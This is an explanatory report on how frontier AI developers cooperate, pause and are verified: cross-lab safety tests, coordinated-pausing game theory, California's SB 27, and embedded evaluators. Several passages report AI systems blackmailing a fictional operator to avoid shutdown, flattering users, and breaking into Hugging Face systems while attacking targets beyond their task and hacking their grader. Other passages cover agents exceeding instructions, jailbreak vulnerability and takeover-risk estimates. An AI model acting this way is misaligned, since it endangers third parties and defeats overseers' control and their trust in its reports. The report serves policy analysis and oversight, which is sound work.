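The most concrete cooperation between rivals has happened outside these bodies. In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's released models, after relaxing some filters that would have interfered with the tests. Both published the results that August under the title *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*.

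Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, mainly in simulated situations that encourage misbehavior. It found that o3 generally behaved better than Claude Opus 4. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more likely to help with simulated misuse, including requests about drugs and biological weapons. All the models from both companies except o3 showed some tendency to flatter users or go along with their false beliefs. Models from both companies also sometimes tried to blackmail a fictional operator to avoid being shut down.

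OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both were good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override those instructions, but they were more vulnerable to some jailbreaks than o3 and o4-mini. On factual questions designed to provoke errors, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70 percent of the time. OpenAI's models answered far more often and made more mistakes. Neither approach is clearly better, and a company that tests only its own models may not notice that it has chosen between them.

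The exercise was valuable because each company published unflattering comparisons, which is good evidence that the companies weren't simply praising each other. But customers were already using all six models, so the tests couldn't prevent a bad release. Each company had also developed its tests largely on its own models, which could make a rival's model look better or worse than it was.

Such testing also depends on goodwill between competitors. That same summer, *Wired* reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude for violating its terms of service, though Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety evaluations. A standing agreement to test unreleased models would be more useful, but each company would have to show its main rival a product before releasing it.

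### The joint warning on cryptography

On December 5, 2026, the two companies issued the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. While testing unreleased models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods, but said that the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies moved up their own adoption of those standards to the first half of 2027.

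The two companies had unusually strong reasons to act jointly. They had found weaknesses in the cryptography independently, so a third company might soon do the same, and neither could remove the danger by staying silent. If one had published its methods to claim credit, attackers would have benefited before users could switch to safer cryptography. By coordinating, the companies warned everyone who uses the affected cryptography and gave up the chance to be first to publish.

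The companies' statement gave no details, but the public did not have to rely on their word alone. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which the United States had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026). The statement is a good model for sharing warnings. It is weaker evidence that rivals would cooperate when doing so required greater sacrifices, because neither company had to delay a product or give up an advantage over the other.

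### Self-interest, absent members and missing sanctions

Critics suspect that industry bodies exist to improve the companies' image and shape the rules in their favour. There are some grounds for this. Four of the six people on the Forum's board have job titles in policy or public affairs. The Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole (2026), told Congress in June that the public and policymakers need trusted channels for information about frontier AI from industry. That is true, but such channels also give the companies influence over what officials hear.

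Smaller companies have less influence. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other large companies met officials at the White House about a voluntary framework for frontier models. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller laboratories were unhappy with the secrecy.

Cooperation between developers can be useful even when it is self-interested, because some of the companies' interests match the public's. The Forum's members share jailbreaks because every developer benefits from learning about them. But the Forum has not set a strict limit, and a developer would not benefit from accepting one that a rival might avoid. This record suggests that industry bodies can be relied on for warnings, tests and vocabulary, but that limits that cost developers money need to come from elsewhere.

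Developers staying out of a group is a more serious problem for a common safety floor than for sharing information. Epoch AI estimates that the five leading developers used the equivalent of about 6.1 million H100s at the end of 2025. The next table shows how much of that capacity belonged to companies in each group.

| Group | Missing from the five | Share of the five's capacity |
| --- | --- | --- |
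| Frontier Model Forum | xAI | 90 percent |
| White House Accord | None | 100 percent |
| Paris Call | Google, Meta, xAI | 48 percent |

The Accord is the most complete by this measure, but no Chinese developer signed it, and neither China nor the United States signed the Paris Call. A warning still helps the companies that receive it, even if others haven't joined. But if a minimum safety standard doesn't cover a strong competitor, every member has a reason to abandon it, as Anthropic and OpenAI have both argued in their own policies.

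The criticism about sanctions has the most evidence behind it. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about meeting the 2023 commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, but the average was a little over half. On protecting model weights, the average was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero. These scores may understate what companies do, especially on security, where companies have good reasons for secrecy, but a promise that outsiders can't check gives them little reassurance even if the company keeps it.

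Companies also assess themselves generously. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, published before the Paris summit of February 2025, lists a great deal of safety work but no commitment that the company had failed to meet. In August 2025, *Time* reported that 60 British parliamentarians had accused Google of breaking its Seoul pledge by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without promptly publishing its safety test results. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments, and the pledge had no procedure for settling the dispute.

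The Seoul pledge changed what companies did. Anthropic and OpenAI had published frameworks in 2023, before the pledge, but most of the twelve frameworks that METR compares came afterwards. The deadline and the requirement to publish probably helped, because anyone could see whether a company had produced a document. Eight of the 20 signers were still missing from METR's comparison in December 2025, ten months after the deadline, and faced no penalty.

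The Seoul pledge also made it easier to legislate. California's SB 53 required the kind of framework that companies had first promised voluntarily. Legislators could demand this without much resistance on cost because most of the affected companies already had one. SB 53 does not include the halting condition, the strictest part of the Seoul pledge.

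## Agreements to pause or slow down together

A developer that slows down alone may lose customers, staff and its lead to rivals that carry on. If the leading developers agree to slow down together, none falls behind the others, but each has a reason to break the agreement in secret. By early December 2026, none of them had announced a binding agreement. Some had slowed parts of their own work, and California legislators had proposed making all the largest developers do so. Supporters use the term "pacing" for deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping development.

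### A pause as a game between two developers

Suppose developers A and B agree to pause. The numbers in this illustration are invented, and the table gives A's result first.

| | B pauses | B secretly continues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A pauses** | 0, 0 | −15, 10 |
| **A secretly continues** | 10, −15 | −5, −5 |

Whatever B does, A gets 10 more by continuing than by pausing. It gets 10 instead of 0 if B pauses, and −5 instead of −15 if B continues. B is in the same position, so both continue and each get −5, although both would have preferred the 0 they would get if both paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

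A penalty can deter developers from breaking the pause if detection is likely enough. Suppose a developer caught continuing loses 40, through fines and lost trust, but keeps the 10 it gained from the research. If p is the chance of detection, cheating is worth 10 − 40p on average, so the pause holds only if p is more than 25 percent. At 20 percent, a developer that cheats still gains 2 on average, while at 30 percent it loses 2.

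In general, the chance of detection has to exceed the gain from cheating divided by the penalty to deter cheating. If AI starts to speed up its own development, a secret head start becomes more valuable. With a penalty of 40 and a gain of 30, the chance of detection would have to exceed three in four, and with a gain above 40, even certain detection would not deter cheating. Taking away the gain upon detection helps a little. With the original gain of 10, it would lower the required chance from one in four to one in five.

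Real developers care about more than winning. A company may pause for its own sake if it fears a catastrophe, or cheat first if it suspects its rival of cheating. Developers also deal with each other repeatedly. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggested that companies could slow down in small steps, each responding to the others, if they all trusted the same risk assessments. It called this very fragile, because if one company defected, all of them could start racing again.

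### The 2023 scheme for coordinated pausing

Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed in September 2023 that a dangerous test result at one developer should stop similar work at all of them. The scheme has five steps:

1. Developers or outside assessors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it and doesn't release it. The developer also stops work on similar models, restricts access to any it has already released, and publishes no related research.
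3. The other developers learn of the result and do the same with their own similar models.
4. The first developer isolates the model, guards it against theft, investigates why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. Work resumes once the model meets a safety threshold, which may be stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

The scheme requires only testing until someone finds a danger, unlike a general moratorium. In August 2026, when OpenAI could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, the scheme would have obliged Anthropic, Google and others to stop work on similar models. But Alaga and Schuett do not specify what makes two models similar. The answer could depend on whether developers compare size, design or training data, and rivals keep most of these details secret.

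The scheme comes in four versions, which differ mainly in who has the power to enforce it.

| Version | Who tests | Who enforces the pause | Who decides when it ends |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Voluntary pausing | Developers, outside assessors or both | Nobody, apart from public pressure and whistleblowers | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | Outside auditor | The other developers, through contractual penalties | The developers together |
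| Mutual auditor | One auditor for all | The auditor | The auditor |
| Legal requirement | Outside auditor | A regulator | The regulator |

Alaga and Schuett think developers should eventually have a legal duty to pause, but they find the mutual auditor particularly promising in the meantime. One auditor would apply the same tests to every developer, and rivals would not need to speak to each other. Under an ordinary pausing agreement, a developer could pay the penalty and carry on, as the game predicts if the penalty is too small. Alaga and Schuett also suggested that the Frontier Model Forum could make pausing a condition of membership, but the Forum's three published conditions do not include it.

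A joint pause can also go wrong even if every company obeys. A developer that is behind might trigger one to catch up, and a leader might trigger one to hold back its rivals. Developers could keep improving their algorithms on small models, then combine the improvements in one large run when the pause ended. The sudden jump in ability might be more dangerous than steady progress. Alaga and Schuett therefore want a pause to slow research as well as releases, although they are less certain about stopping related research than about stopping its publication.

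### Competition law

Competition law exists to prevent conduct such as rivals agreeing to hold back their products. In the EU, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits anticompetitive agreements between companies and makes them void. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade.

An agreement to pause may break competition law even if it is meant to protect the public. Alaga and Schuett, who are not competition lawyers, warn that American courts may reject a defence based on public benefit. The Supreme Court did so in 1978, when a society of engineers argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work. EU law is more flexible. Article 101(3) exempts some agreements that promote technical or economic progress, but only if consumers get a fair share of the benefit and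 the agreement doesn't eliminate competition. An agreement that included all the leading developers might not meet the last condition.

Alaga and Schuett suggest ways to reduce the legal risk. Each developer could promise to pause without discussing it with the others, or an auditor could pass on the news of a failed test. They also say developers should not exchange commercially sensitive information, restrict prices or output in a way that lets them profit, or retaliate against companies that stay out. They expect that separate agreements with a third party such as the Forum would be lawful. That may be optimistic, since American courts can treat separate contracts with one intermediary as an agreement between the rivals if each signs on the understanding that the others will.

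Governments could also grant an exemption. Alaga and Schuett suggest exploring a limited exemption for pausing, and point to precedents in other industries. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging, and will require government support". A narrow exemption could cover talks about dangerous capabilities and the length of a pause, but not talks about prices or customers. A law ordering every large developer to slow down would avoid most of the problem, because the companies wouldn't have to agree with each other.

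### What happened in 2026

Slowing down became a mainstream proposal in 2026 because AI began to speed up AI research and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. In Amodei's account, a swarm of agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system grading them, and some agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over a large share of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He adds that similar but less severe incidents have happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

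In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signers included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and senior staff at Google. They wanted the option to slow down but did not call for an immediate slowdown. They wrote that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, which matches the game.

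OpenAI then stopped some of its training for two weeks, while its rivals were free to continue. Fortune (2026) reported the halt in August, along with new security controls that followed the Hugging Face break-in.

In September, Amodei proposed a three-step plan. First, companies would admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors with lasting access similar to an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman both responded favourably to the plan, but that does not commit them to it.

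Anthropic went further in November with its 14-day waiting period and delay to pre-training. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei as saying that the delay runs from November to January. No incident prompted the decision, and Lotz reports that the company would extend the delay if necessary.

| Step | Whom it bound | What it required |
| --- | --- | --- |
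| Employees' statement, July | Nobody | Nothing, but it asked the US government to support work on pacing |
| OpenAI's halt, reported in August | OpenAI | No work on some training runs for two weeks |
| Amodei's plan, September | Anthropic, for the first step only | Access for embedded evaluators |
| Waiting period, November | Anthropic | 14 days before a model that "advances the frontier" can help improve later models |
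| Pre-training delay, November | Anthropic | At least six weeks before pre-training its next model |

Each practical restriction in the table is a promise or decision by a single company. These restrictions show that a leading developer can withstand a short delay, but they are little evidence of whether rivals would keep an agreement. OpenAI and Anthropic could each reverse its decision without breaking a promise to the other.

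### Three ways to slow down

Of the possible triggers for a pause, a capability threshold is the most closely tied to danger. In his November essay, Amodei supports a legal version of this, in which the government could block a model's release, or its training and use inside the company, if the model poses an unacceptable risk to the public. The drawback is that someone has to judge the risk from tests that can miss dangerous abilities, while the company loses money every day it waits.

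A waiting period applies to every new frontier model, whether or not a test finds anything wrong. Amodei proposes a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend substantially. He aims to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors without human involvement or understanding. Developers already use AI for simpler tasks, such as writing code to filter data, and a waiting period avoids having to decide exactly which kinds of AI help are too much.

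A waiting period before a company can use a new model in its own research has a greater effect as progress speeds up. If the company produces a new model every 180 days, a 60-day wait takes up a third of the time until the next one. If new models arrive every 45 days, the same wait means the company always does its research with a model at least one generation old. In August, the AI Futures Project suggested a much longer wait of perhaps nine months. It expects customers would then often get a model before the developer's own researchers could use it, giving the public more time to react. A wait also delays the chance for a model skilled enough to sabotage research to do so.

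A cap on research compute limits the share of a developer's computing capacity that goes into improving its models. The AI Futures Project's example would require companies to use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve customers and 25 percent for safety research, leaving 5 percent for improving capabilities. This would be a drastic cut, since OpenAI used about half of its compute for research of all kinds in 2025. Companies would also have to publish most of the code and results from their safety research, so a company that disguised capabilities work as safety work would be paying for research that also benefited its rivals.

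Developers could still use the customers' share for their own benefit. For example, an outside company could use a developer's model to generate training data, then sell that data to the developer. The AI Futures Project would ban such purchases, along with training on customer data.

| Mechanism | When it applies | When it slows progress most | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pause triggered by a capability threshold | After a model fails a test | When a test finds a danger | Tests can miss abilities, and companies can dispute the results |
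| Waiting period | After every new frontier model | When AI does most of the research | Someone has to decide what counts as AI research |
| Cap on research compute | All the time | At once, while models are still less capable | Better algorithms still raise capabilities |

A cap works early and a waiting period works late, so they complement each other. Developers could add a capability threshold to either as an emergency brake.

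### SB 27 as a worked case

California's SB 27 combines a waiting period with a compute cap. According to Lifland and colleagues, both would begin on April 1, 2027, and apply to developers that meet the bill's spending and model-size tests. The bill leaves blank the length of the wait and the percentage of compute allowed for research.

The waiting period would start when a model's weights last changed. Until it ended, the developer could train the model further, test it, serve it to customers or use it for safety and security. The developer could not use the model to automate frontier AI research, or use the model's output to significantly improve how it designs or trains frontier models. Since any further training would restart the waiting period, a company that often updates its models would have to keep unchanged copies for research.

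The compute cap would cover training, experiments and running AI agents for research. Developers would also have to report how they divide their compute, what their models can do, and how much AI speeds up their employees' work. Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* describes these reports as monthly and subject to independent verification. From July 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services could limit the rate of progress in other ways or set a minimum amount of compute for safety.

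The bill's most serious gap is its exemption for models trained with 10^25 FLOP or less. A developer could do its research with these smaller models, which would be exempt from the wait and perhaps from the cap. Lifland and colleagues argue that algorithms are probably improving fast enough for a new model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP to outperform larger models that have been held back for several months.

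The published rates of progress support this only in part. Epoch AI's best guess is that the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold each year. At that rate, a new model trained with 10^25 FLOP would match one trained with 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP six months earlier, or with 10^26 FLOP a year earlier. For it to match a six-month-old model trained with 10^26 FLOP, the compute needed would have to fall a hundredfold each year, and the largest training runs of 2025 used more than 10^26 FLOP. But progress may have sped up since those estimates, and distillation could further improve small models. Like any fixed compute threshold, the exemption also allows more capable models every year. Removing it, as Lifland and colleagues recommend, would be safer than relying on a particular rate of progress.

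Enforcement would be weak at first. Independent verification of the reports would begin only on October 1, 2028, 18 months after the cap, and the regulator would have no power to audit companies in the meantime. The chance of detection would therefore be low when a head start might be most valuable. Developers could also choose how to count their operations and which chips to assign to research, so a company with many kinds of chip could make its research share look smaller.

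The penalty is also partly undecided. Fines could reach $1 million or an unspecified percentage of global annual revenue, whichever is greater, for each violation on each day. In August, Fortune reported that Anthropic was on course for $65 billion in annual revenue. For a company that size, a year of daily $1 million fines would cost about 0.6 percent of revenue, which might be worth paying for a lead. If legislators set the percentage at 0.1, the fine would be $65 million a day, or more than a third of revenue over a year. The attorney general could also ask a court to order the company to stop.

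### How much time the measures might buy

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate the effects of Anthropic's measures and Amodei's proposed law. The estimates use two milestones. The first is AI that matches the best human AI researchers and fully automates their work, and the later one is AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

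| Measure | Assumptions | Median delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14-day waiting period | The developer applies it throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks to the first milestone and 4 weeks to the second |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | It starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model | About 2 months to the first milestone and 3.5 to 5 months to the second |
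| Six-week delay to pre-training | Other research continues | 2 to 3 days before dangerous capabilities arrive |

A wait delays the second milestone more than the first because it holds up each generation of models in turn. The pre-training delay has little effect because it happens once and researchers keep working on everything else. Lifland thinks the forecasting model slightly underestimates that delay, but even a week would be far less than the six weeks in the headlines. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the American companies are so close together. Both can be right, because Amodei is measuring what Anthropic gives up to its rivals and Lifland is measuring how much later dangerous AI arrives. Anthropic could therefore give up a lot to its rivals for a small gain in safety.

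The estimates for the waiting periods are optimistic. Lifland acknowledges that a law is unlikely to start in January or to cover every small improvement, and Anthropic's rule covers only models that the company decides advance the frontier. The results also depend on the forecasters expecting AI to speed up its own development dramatically soon. If progress stays steadier, a waiting period will delay it less, though the delay will also be less necessary.

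Lifland and colleagues say that SB 27 might, quite optimistically, gain a year or so. Nobody can calculate its effect properly until legislators fill in the details it leaves blank. The forecasters also worry that the bill will come too late. One of them gives May 2027 as his median date for the first milestone, a month after the bill's limits would take effect.

### The case for a full halt

Lifland thinks even a year would be far too short. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. He expects that making superintelligent AI safe with high confidence will take many years. If China seemed determined to race regardless of what it was offered, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as possible while staying ahead.

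Some legislators have also proposed moratoriums. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a package, introduced on the same day as SB 27, that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI. According to Mowshowitz, SB 11, another bill introduced that day, would impose an outright moratorium.

Amodei objects that authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, that a halt would postpone great benefits such as cures for diseases, and that developers can build AI safely. He also thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers couldn't learn much about the dangers from the models they had then. Today's models show those dangers, and he believes that spending an extra year or two studying them could greatly reduce the risk. The central disagreement is therefore about how long the safety work will take. A modest slowdown could be enough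 if Amodei is right, but it would only postpone the problem if Lifland is.

A halt is simpler to define than a partial slowdown, but it isn't necessarily safer to end. The AI Futures Project warns that an international agreement could keep large amounts of compute from being used to improve AI. If the agreement collapsed, developers could put all of that compute into research at once.

### Losing to China

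The strongest objection to one country slowing down is that others may not follow. In 2023, Alaga and Schuett thought this objection was overblown, partly because Chinese companies had less incentive to build frontier models. That reason is weaker now that Chinese developers make the best open-weight models.

Amodei says American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. The AI Futures Project puts the lead at about 4 to 8 months, but estimates that China would need around a year to catch up if American companies stopped. It argues that much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using American algorithms, so China would slow down too if American companies did. American companies could also use the time to protect their model weights, since racing faster gains the United States little if a Chinese spy can copy the winning model.

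By these estimates, the United States could adopt a 60- to 90-day waiting period without losing its lead, while a halt of several years would need China's agreement. The lead is uncertain, though, and months used now would not be available later, when models might be more dangerous and the extra time more useful for research.

### Entrenching the leaders

Karpf objects to letting the AI industry set its own pace, and points out that Amodei called for a slowdown while Anthropic was in the lead. A leading company has an obvious interest in keeping its rivals behind it. That interest is a good reason to distrust a private agreement among the leaders, particularly one that lets them decide together when to resume.

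This objection is weaker against SB 27, because the bill restricts only the largest developers. If legislators set the research cap at 20 percent, OpenAI, whose capacity at the end of 2025 was equivalent to 1.7 million H100s, could use 340,000 for research, and SpaceXAI could use 120,000 of its 600,000. A start-up spending just under $1 billion a year on chips could rent about 63,000 H100s at Heim and Koessler's price and use them all for research. The cap would help the start-up catch up with both companies, but it would not change the order of the leaders, since each could use the same share of its capacity for research.

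The cap could still hurt smaller companies in another way. If the leaders have to move most of their chips out of research, they will probably use many of them to serve customers. The extra supply could push down prices, which would be good for customers but hard on smaller companies that sell access to their own models.

### Safety cases instead of speed limits

A safety case is a reasoned argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Some people would rather require one than limit the speed of research. A company with a strong case could move quickly, but a company that caught its model trying to sabotage its successor would have to withdraw the model and fix the problem. A waiting period would apply equally to both companies. A company could also strengthen its safety case with precautions that would not count under a speed limit, such as choosing a less efficient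 design whose reasoning humans can follow.

In August, the AI Futures Project called a version of this approach its best guess at the ideal system. Outside assessors would estimate each company's risk of causing an irreversible AI takeover, and the government would set a maximum. The project's example allows roughly 1 percent a month for each of three companies, which adds up to about a 42 percent chance of takeover over a year and a half (1 − 0.99^54). The project acknowledges that this is enormously high, but in its example the risk without any slowdown is 75 percent. These figures are illustrative. The difficulty with the method is that nobody yet knows how to estimate such a risk to within a few percentage points, let alone distinguish 1 percent a month from 2.

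Companies would press assessors to accept weak arguments, and a hostile government could use a subjective standard to punish a company it disliked. Rules based on compute shares and waiting times would make both harder, although people could still argue about what counts as research. By late November, the AI Futures Project had concluded that safety cases were not the right way to pace development for now. Amodei is more hopeful about restricting models whose capabilities exceed what their safeguards can handle. Until assessors have better evidence for their estimates, a speed limit is the more practical basis for a law, supplemented by the power to block a particular model.

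## Checking what happens inside a company

Speed limits and safety cases depend on facts that developers can see but the public can't. Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Customers know when a model goes on sale, but not when its training ended or when Anthropic's researchers first used it. Verification means establishing such facts from evidence the company doesn't control, but most of the evidence is on the company's computers.

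### What an outsider would need to see

| Claim | Evidence an outsider would need | Who holds it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The company tested its model properly | The exact version tested, the tools and number of attempts allowed, full transcripts, and any results the company left out | The developer, and outside testers for their own tests |
| The safeguards work | Records of what the filters blocked and missed, reports of jailbreaks and break-ins, and a chance to attack the safeguards | The developer, and anyone who has found a way around them |
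| Internal use stays within limits | Logs of what AI agents did, the dates when training ended and research use began, and the division of compute between teams | The developer, and to some extent the company that rents out the chips |
| The company reports its incidents | Complete logs, internal incident records and staff accounts | The developer, its employees and any victims |

The claim about incidents is the hardest to check because an outsider has to look for incidents the company didn't report. A company that reports no incidents may be safe, secretive or unaware of what its models are doing.

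Some checks can begin before training. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (Belfield, 2025) lists facts a developer already has at that stage, including the planned dates, the expected compute, a description of the data and the expected level of capability. These should be consistent. If a developer plans a long run on a large data set but forecasts only a modest model, a regulator has reason to ask questions. Belfield also proposes that companies name their outside testers in advance and state how many weeks the testers will get, so that anyone can later check whether they got that time.

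### Broken promises and missing evidence

In the most detailed check on voluntary promises, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight White House commitments of 2023 into 30 indicators and scored companies using only their public disclosures.

The study gave 11 companies a zero for protecting model weights because it found no public evidence of protection, but the weights may still have been protected. The scores can also be too generous, because a company can earn credit for announcing a programme that works badly. The study is therefore good evidence of what companies disclose, but weaker evidence of what they do.

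The Seoul pledge is easier to judge because one of its promises was to publish a safety framework. Unless METR overlooked a document, the eight signers missing from its comparison had broken that promise. But a published framework doesn't prove that a company follows it. The dispute over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was about late publication of test results, and Google may well have run the tests on time. When a rule requires disclosure, outsiders can tell that a company has broken it by not disclosing, without having to guess why the company was silent.

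### What companies report about themselves

Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 is 186 pages long. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz writes that he was sceptical of such reports at first but changed his mind because this one revealed alarming information that the company could have withheld. His favourable view depends on Anthropic not leaving out the worst, which readers of the public version can't check.

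METR could check part of it because it also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. In the public one, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private one, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered that more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

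Both versions were defensible. But Anthropic's threshold was two, so the public could conclude that the company was under it, while METR knew that the figure was too close to the threshold to tell. Five days after METR published its review, Anthropic disclosed that it had met the threshold.

### Who picks and pays the auditor

An auditor checks a company's claims against a standard and reports whether they hold. A committee of the California Assembly added mandatory third-party audits to SB 53 in July 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025), but the final law does not require them.

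California has since started to regulate the auditors themselves. In September 2026, Governor Newsom signed SB 813, which sets standards for organisations that audit AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of auditors (Johnson, 2026, *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*). According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of an earlier version of AB 1405, auditors would have to enrol from January 2027, but only for audits that state law requires. If that limit survived, the registry will have little effect on frontier developers until California requires them to be audited.

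An auditor that the company chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient, because a strict one may not be hired again. METR avoids part of this problem. Anthropic doesn't pay it, and it refuses donations from AI companies and their employees, according to *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. Its money comes from individuals, charities and government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute. In the six months to August 2026, METR raised about $71 million in commitments, so it doesn't need a developer's fees.

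Anthropic still chose METR, and it can choose someone else next time. It has also appointed SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists expertise and independence among the things evaluators need, and defines independence as holding no equity in the company and not depending on it financially or operationally. This test is reasonable, but Anthropic itself decides who meets it. Johnson reports that more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September calling for standards for independent evaluators.

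### Incident reports and whistleblowers

Under SB 53, a frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to the public. But the law's definition of an incident limits what developers must report. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or injury. When a model deceives its developer to get around controls, the deception counts only if it greatly increases the risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour.

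Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) concludes that it is unclear whether any incident of the past year met the threshold for reporting, including the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI agents. The agents injured nobody, and they were taking a cyber test at the time. A lawyer could argue either way about whether that test was "designed" to bring out deception. Much of what the public knows about these incidents comes from companies that chose to disclose them. METR helped investigate the Hugging Face attack and read thousands of logs on laptops that the company supplied, but it had no legal right to see the logs.

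New cases of AI agents going beyond their instructions came to light every week or two between late August and mid-October 2026, according to Сизов (2026) in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*.

Whistleblowers can reveal what a company has decided not to report. California's SB 53 protects "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who discovers a hidden break-in isn't covered, although the state's general whistleblower law may still help. Even a protected employee risks their career and must be able to point to a clear breach. A breach is much easier to identify if the company has promised to wait 14 days than if it has promised "appropriate" monitoring.

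### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator might hear about such a problem without anyone having to make a formal accusation. When Amodei committed Anthropic to the idea in September 2026, he gave evaluators the jobs of verifying that the company keeps its safety commitments, reporting incidents, and helping to assess both its finished models and how it trains them. He called this the key step toward being able to verify any promise to slow down.

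On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had started giving METR this access. Six METR staff have company laptops, office space, and access to internal tools roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues. OpenAI had announced no similar plan by October 19, according to IT之家.

METR's access and Anthropic's control over what METR publishes have varied between pieces of work. The October terms in the table come from Сизов. The information on the two pieces of work comes from METR's own publications and Bot Mutiny's summary of them, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

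| Work | What METR could see | Anthropic's control over the text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Review of the risk report's section on misalignment, published October 20 | The internal risk report only | Could veto or redact anything, but redacted nothing |
| Terms announced October 15 | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessors see | No veto. Can redact set categories, such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture. METR may say whether it finds a redaction justified |
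| Assessment of how much AI speeds up research, published November 5 | Data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, and about 15 staff interviews | Could redact any non-public information, and redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe the October review as relatively lightweight and say they expect future reviews to have different terms. The November assessment had much better access, but it came with a broader right of redaction than Anthropic had announced three weeks earlier. The work had begun on August 12, two months before the announcement, which may explain the difference.

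METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index suggested a speed-up of 1.9 times, but the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the speed-up.

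Outsiders can read these conclusions but can't repeat the analysis. Anthropic said the redactions removed information that could help other developers go faster. That is a good reason, since publishing it would defeat the purpose of slowing down. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know where they have to trust its judgement.

### The comparison with bank supervisors

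Anthropic and Amodei both compare embedded evaluators to the government examiners who work inside large banks. The comparison is accurate about the evaluators' access but overstates their power. A bank examiner works for an agency that can demand records and order changes, and the bank can't remove the examiner. Gyges (2026) objects in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has no authority Anthropic couldn't take away.

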